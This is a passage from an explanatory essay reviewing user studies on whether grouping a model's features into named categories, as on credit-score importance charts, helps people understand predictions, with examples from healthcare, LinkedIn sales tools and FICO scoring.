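Twenty-one nurses and doctors from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh discussed the prototypes in three focus groups of about 90 minutes each. All preferred displays that took less effort to process, with features grouped by measurement and risks given as percentages rather than odds. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display, while doctors wanted one they could explore.

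This is good evidence of what these clinicians liked, but Barda and colleagues did not time them or check whether they read the grouped bars correctly. The groups were also unusually natural, because clinicians already think of creatinine as one thing. With a category such as "applicant profile", readers have to combine facts they would normally keep apart.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, measured speed and tested merging details separately from deleting them. They taught 99 people to classify descriptions of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants studied two examples with a written explanation, such as "this cactus grows slowly because it has many arms, few spines, a thick stem and so on". They then classified six new specimens with no explanation on the screen.

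One group received full explanations. For a second group, the researchers merged details that led to the same result, so that a flower's habitat became "water or mud". For a third, they deleted details that made no difference, and for a fourth they did both.

Merging alone did not make people faster. The group with both merging and deletion answered significantly faster than the groups with full explanations or merging alone. Saribatur and colleagues credit deletion for the gain in speed, but they report no significant gain for the small group that had deletion alone. They timed people on the new specimens, after the explanations had disappeared, so the times show how quickly people applied what they had learned rather than how long they needed to read an explanation.

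If the result carries over to charts, a lender might save readers more effort by dropping unimportant bars than by merging them. One participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, wanted to hide every feature below a cutoff to reduce mental effort. Another suggestion was to show only the order of the features and reveal the scores on request. However, a cutoff can hide weak features that matter together.

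### Familiar names

Developers often name features for their own convenience, and a chart that prints those names unchanged can be unreadable. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a system that LinkedIn built to explain sales predictions to its sales staff. One model predicted which customers would buy more space for job advertisements, and its features had names such as "job_view_s4". The system's users arrange the features in four layers, with help from the model's owners.

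| Layer | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | job_view_s3 and job_view_s4 | The data the model uses: views per job two months ago and last month |
| Super-feature | Views per job | Combines closely related features in one sentence |
| Ultra-feature | Job view | Removes near-duplicates, such as sentences on both views and viewers |
| Category | Product performance | Collects related sentences into a paragraph |

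The staff read short texts rather than charts. A typical sentence reported that views per job had risen from 200 to 300 in a month. It used a familiar name but kept the underlying values. The system ranks each sentence by its most important feature, so a group cannot reach the top just by having many members. For the same reason, the system can rank a group too low if its features are weak separately but strong together.

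Names made of familiar words could still confuse people. Sales staff were confused by a sentence about the "distinct countries of job posts", which could mean the countries where viewers lived or where employers were looking for workers. The developers learned of the problem only when staff complained, and then reviewed the wording with them in a series of meetings.

The results for users are encouraging but provide little evidence about grouping, because nobody compared the same explanations with and without the layers. Ten sales representatives rated the recommendations 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. Staff clicked on the new alerts more often than on older alerts based on simple rules. In one part of the business, they clicked 5.9% of the times a new alert appeared, against 2.4% for the older ones, and in another the rates were 2.3% and 1.7%. But the new alerts used different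 predictions as well as different explanations. In a later experiment, 17.0% of sales opportunities succeeded for accounts with the new alerts and 14.0% for accounts without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) explain why features need more than readable names. Drawing on their work with experts in five fields, including child welfare, online education and surgery, they propose a list of properties that a feature may need. The table shows those most relevant to categories.

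| Property | Meaning | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes that people know | "x12" |
| Human-worded | Uses the wording that people find most natural | "Gender is male: true" instead of "gender: male" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that people can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | People can see why it would relate to the outcome | Missing birth dates for both parents, as a sign of lower risk to a child |
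| Trackable | People can trace it back to the original data | A "quality" score for a car, made from several other features |
| Simulatable | People could recalculate it themselves | "Test grade over time", which might be a trend or a comparison with the average |

The list also includes abstract concepts, which experts build from several features. An online course might combine hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation". Zytek and colleagues think such concepts can be much quicker to understand than a long list of features. Their example of the car's quality score is easy to read, but readers cannot trace or recalculate it. The same is true of "payment history" unless the lender publishes what it contains. The list summarizes the researchers' experience, and they did not test whether features with more of these properties lead to better answers.

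*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding of a feature on a five-point scale. The questionnaire has eight items for numerical features and nine for features with named values, covering both what the feature measures and how it relates to the outcome. The average rating is the feature's understandability score.

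In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) then tested whether explanations improve when a model uses features with higher scores. They used data on telephone customers who might change provider and on patients who might smoke. For each dataset, they fitted one model to the five most important features and another to the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most important. In the medical data, the second model used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and a measure of creatinine. The two models were about equally accurate.

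Sixty people saw pairs of written explanations, one from each model, and chose the one they understood better. They chose the explanation with the more understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and about 71.5% of the time for the medical data. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The ratings for the two models differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

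The second result is closer to ordinary use, because a loan applicant normally sees one chart and has nothing to compare it with. Rossberg and colleagues point out that the rating scale may be too imprecise to detect a real improvement. Participants also judged their own understanding, and nobody tested it. The feature ratings have the same limitation. Among the features, "hearing (right)" scored rather low even though its words are simple, and the researchers suspect that the unit of measurement confused people.

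These experiments also changed the model. Grouping instead puts a familiar name on the same features, so a chart with a bar for "liver health" would still describe a model that uses the enzyme. This can be an advantage, because merging bars on a chart doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. On the medical data, both five-feature models had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy for smokers and non-smokers) of about 75.5%, compared with about 83% for models with all 24 features. The researchers tuned these models differently, so the gap is only approximate, but it shows that a lender who uses fewer features may get worse predictions.

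### From less effort to better understanding

The best evidence that grouping improves objective understanding comes from the experiment on flowers and cacti. People whose explanations had merged details classified new specimens more accurately than people with full explanations, and so did people whose explanations had some details merged and others deleted. Deletion alone had no significant effect. Merging did not improve speed, which suggests that its benefit does not come simply from saving effort. Saribatur and colleagues think merging helped people organise the rule in their minds.

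The merged details had no category names. Participants read "water or mud" rather than "wet habitat", so a familiar label was not what helped them. A good label might have helped more, because earlier research had found that a list of examples does not necessarily bring the general concept to mind.

The result is fragile. The overall difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.049). The comparisons with full explanations had p-values of 0.009 and 0.016, apparently without correction for the number of pairs. A strict correction for six possible pairs would require a p-value below about 0.008, and both are above that. The groups were also uneven, with 44 people receiving both changes and 15 to 19 in each of the other groups.

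Rules and importance charts also support different tasks. People can apply a rule containing "water or mud" directly to a new flower, because either habitat leads to the same answer. They cannot learn from a bar for payment history whether a missed payment is equivalent to a bankruptcy, or how either would affect a particular applicant's score. Clearer rules can therefore help people predict a model's output even if clearer charts do not.

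An earlier series of experiments varied the number of features in the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula and half saw only its predictions. A further group had no model. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for typical apartments.

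People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which supports the idea that people understand short explanations better. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

Seeing a formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models priced it too high because they gave so much weight to bathrooms, and people who had seen a formula corrected this prediction less than people who had not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results. In a later experiment, the disadvantage essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues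 suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates for typical apartments had the largest errors. On this evidence, developers who want to reveal a model's workings have a good reason to keep what they show short.

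However, the short version in these experiments was complete, because the model had only two features and participants could see both weights. A lender who merges thirty features into five categories still has a model with thirty features, and nobody can work out its predictions from five bars. The experiments are therefore better evidence for using simpler models than for simplifying the charts of complicated ones.

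Barda (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions*, tested the final version of a grouped display with healthcare providers in a laboratory. The display improved their opinion of using the model in practice, but had no significant effect on how accurate, confident or fast their decisions were. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a real benefit. It compared the display with the prediction alone and with no model, so it could not show whether grouped features worked better than separate ones.

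Leaving out detail may help people rely on a model more sensibly, even if it does not help them understand it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a study by Bussone and colleagues of primary care physicians who diagnosed balance disorders with a computer's advice. One version of the system gave a full explanation, with the inputs associated with the diagnosis, and the other gave fewer details. Physicians who saw the full explanation became over-reliant on the advice. A shorter chart might avoid some of this over-reliance, but it also gives an expert fewer chances to notice that the model is using the wrong information.

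### The detail that categories hide

Saribatur and colleagues offer a precise test of whether hidden detail matters. Start with a set of rules P and a collection of cases. Let m be a simplification that merges some details and deletes others, and let AS stand for the conclusions that follow from the rules. The simplification is safe if, for every case F in the collection,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

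People reach the same conclusions whether they apply the full rules and then simplify, or simplify first and then apply the shorter rules.

In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, lives in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. Merging water and mud is always safe because the rule treats them alike. Dropping the condition about spiky leaves is safe only if every flower in the collection has them. If the collection also included a flower with smooth leaves and a large head that grows in mud, the shorter rule would wrongly predict that it has a scent.

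The researchers applied this test to all the specimens in their experiment, so participants never saw one for which the short explanation was wrong. The experiment therefore shows what simplification can do when the missing detail makes no difference. Categories on an importance chart usually leave out details that matter. FICO considers how recent, severe and frequent late payments are, and one recent late payment can hurt a score more than several from long ago. Two people with the same number of late payments can need different advice, but the chart shows both of them the same bar for payment history.

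The category name "Amounts owed" can mislead people into thinking that only the debt matters. One of the most important factors in the category is credit utilisation, the share of a person's available credit that they are using. Someone who owes $2,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000 has a utilisation of 20%. If they close an unused card with a $5,000 limit, they still owe $2,000, but their utilisation doubles to 40%. FICO advises against closing unused cards as a way to raise a score and gives the age of the accounts as its reason, so closing a card can affect two categories at once.

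The category "New credit" hides an exception that could cost people money. The score excludes mortgage, car loan and student loan enquiries from the previous 30 days, and generally counts a cluster of older ones as a single enquiry, so people can compare lenders over a few weeks without an immediate penalty. A borrower who sees the category but not the small print might apply to only one mortgage lender, to avoid lowering their score with several applications.

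For other purposes, the hidden detail is unimportant. The five categories are enough for someone who only wants to know what kinds of information go into a credit score. They show that the score depends heavily on past payments and current debts, and this reader doesn't need to know how it distinguishes a payment 30 days late from one 90 days late. Someone deciding whether to close a card does need detail that the categories hide.

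Expertise also affects whether people need summaries or detail, though not always in the same way. Zytek and colleagues suggest that child welfare screeners, who had complained of too much information, might benefit from a single count of abuse referrals instead of separate counts for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. But six experienced clinicians who worked with the team on a model of complications after heart surgery found some summaries harder to interpret than the original data. A patient's pulse over time was often more useful to them than its average. Security analysts also preferred the original network logs to features calculated from them, because they could see in the logs which websites a suspicious computer had contacted.

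The clinicians in Barda's focus groups preferred grouped bars but also wanted the original values. If a low score on a test of consciousness had raised a child's predicted risk, they needed to know whether doctors had sedated the child at the time, which neither a bar for the test nor a bar for a wider category could show.

### Categories that readers can open

One compromise is to show categories first and let readers open them to see the individual features. Barda and colleagues chose this for their final display. Each bar represents a measurement, hovering over it shows its individual features, and a table beside the chart lists their values. With Owen values, the features' contributions would add up to their category's total.

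*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) makes the general case for this approach. In conversation, people explain themselves when the situation calls for it, and a computer system could also start with a short explanation and add more on request. For a risk score, it might first show a sentence or two and later offer a tool for changing the facts and seeing the new score. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that people benefit from simplified feedback at first, and that a high-level explanation can prepare them for detailed ones. It also reports an experiment with 199 people on university admissions, in which interactive displays improved understanding of the algorithm more than fixed ones. None of these studies tested expandable categories on an importance chart.

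The approach depends on people asking for detail when they need it, and many do not. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) studied people who received hints from an AI system while solving constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values that obey a set of rules. People in the control group had to press a button to see why they had received a hint, and nine never looked at an explanation. Four saw no need for one, three had not noticed the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem.

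A second group of 20 saw the first page of the explanation together with the hint, and interacted with the explanations more. Ten of them tried to close it early and got a message asking them to confirm, but most closed it anyway. Showing the explanation immediately seems to have mattered more than urging people to read it.

LinkedIn's figures also suggest that optional detail attracts few clicks. The more popular of its two sets of new alerts received only 41 clicks in 694 appearances, or about 6%. An alert could appear to the same person several times, so the share of staff who opened one may be higher. Still, that click rate is low for salespeople whose job was to act on such information.

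A better button would help the three people who overlooked it, but not the four who saw no need for it. Readers of a category chart are likely to see even less need to look further, because a bar labelled "payment history" looks complete. They may fill the gaps with assumptions without noticing, as in the interviews about credit card limits. An applicant who takes "amounts owed" to mean total debt has no reason to open the category and find credit utilisation inside.

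Opening every category at the start would solve this problem but bring back the long chart. A lender could instead open only the categories that have a label likely to mislead or contain a sensitive feature. "Amounts owed" would then appear with utilisation visible beneath it, and a category that contained sex would show a separate bar for sex. The note about unusual apartments gives some reason to expect that a specific prompt can direct people's attention, but it concerned individual cases, and nobody has tried such a prompt on a global chart.

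Along with a person's score, FICO lists the factors that most affected it, starting with the most influential. This list is a local explanation. A person with a short credit history can learn from it that the usual percentages are a poor guide to their own case, which they couldn't learn from the five-category chart alone.
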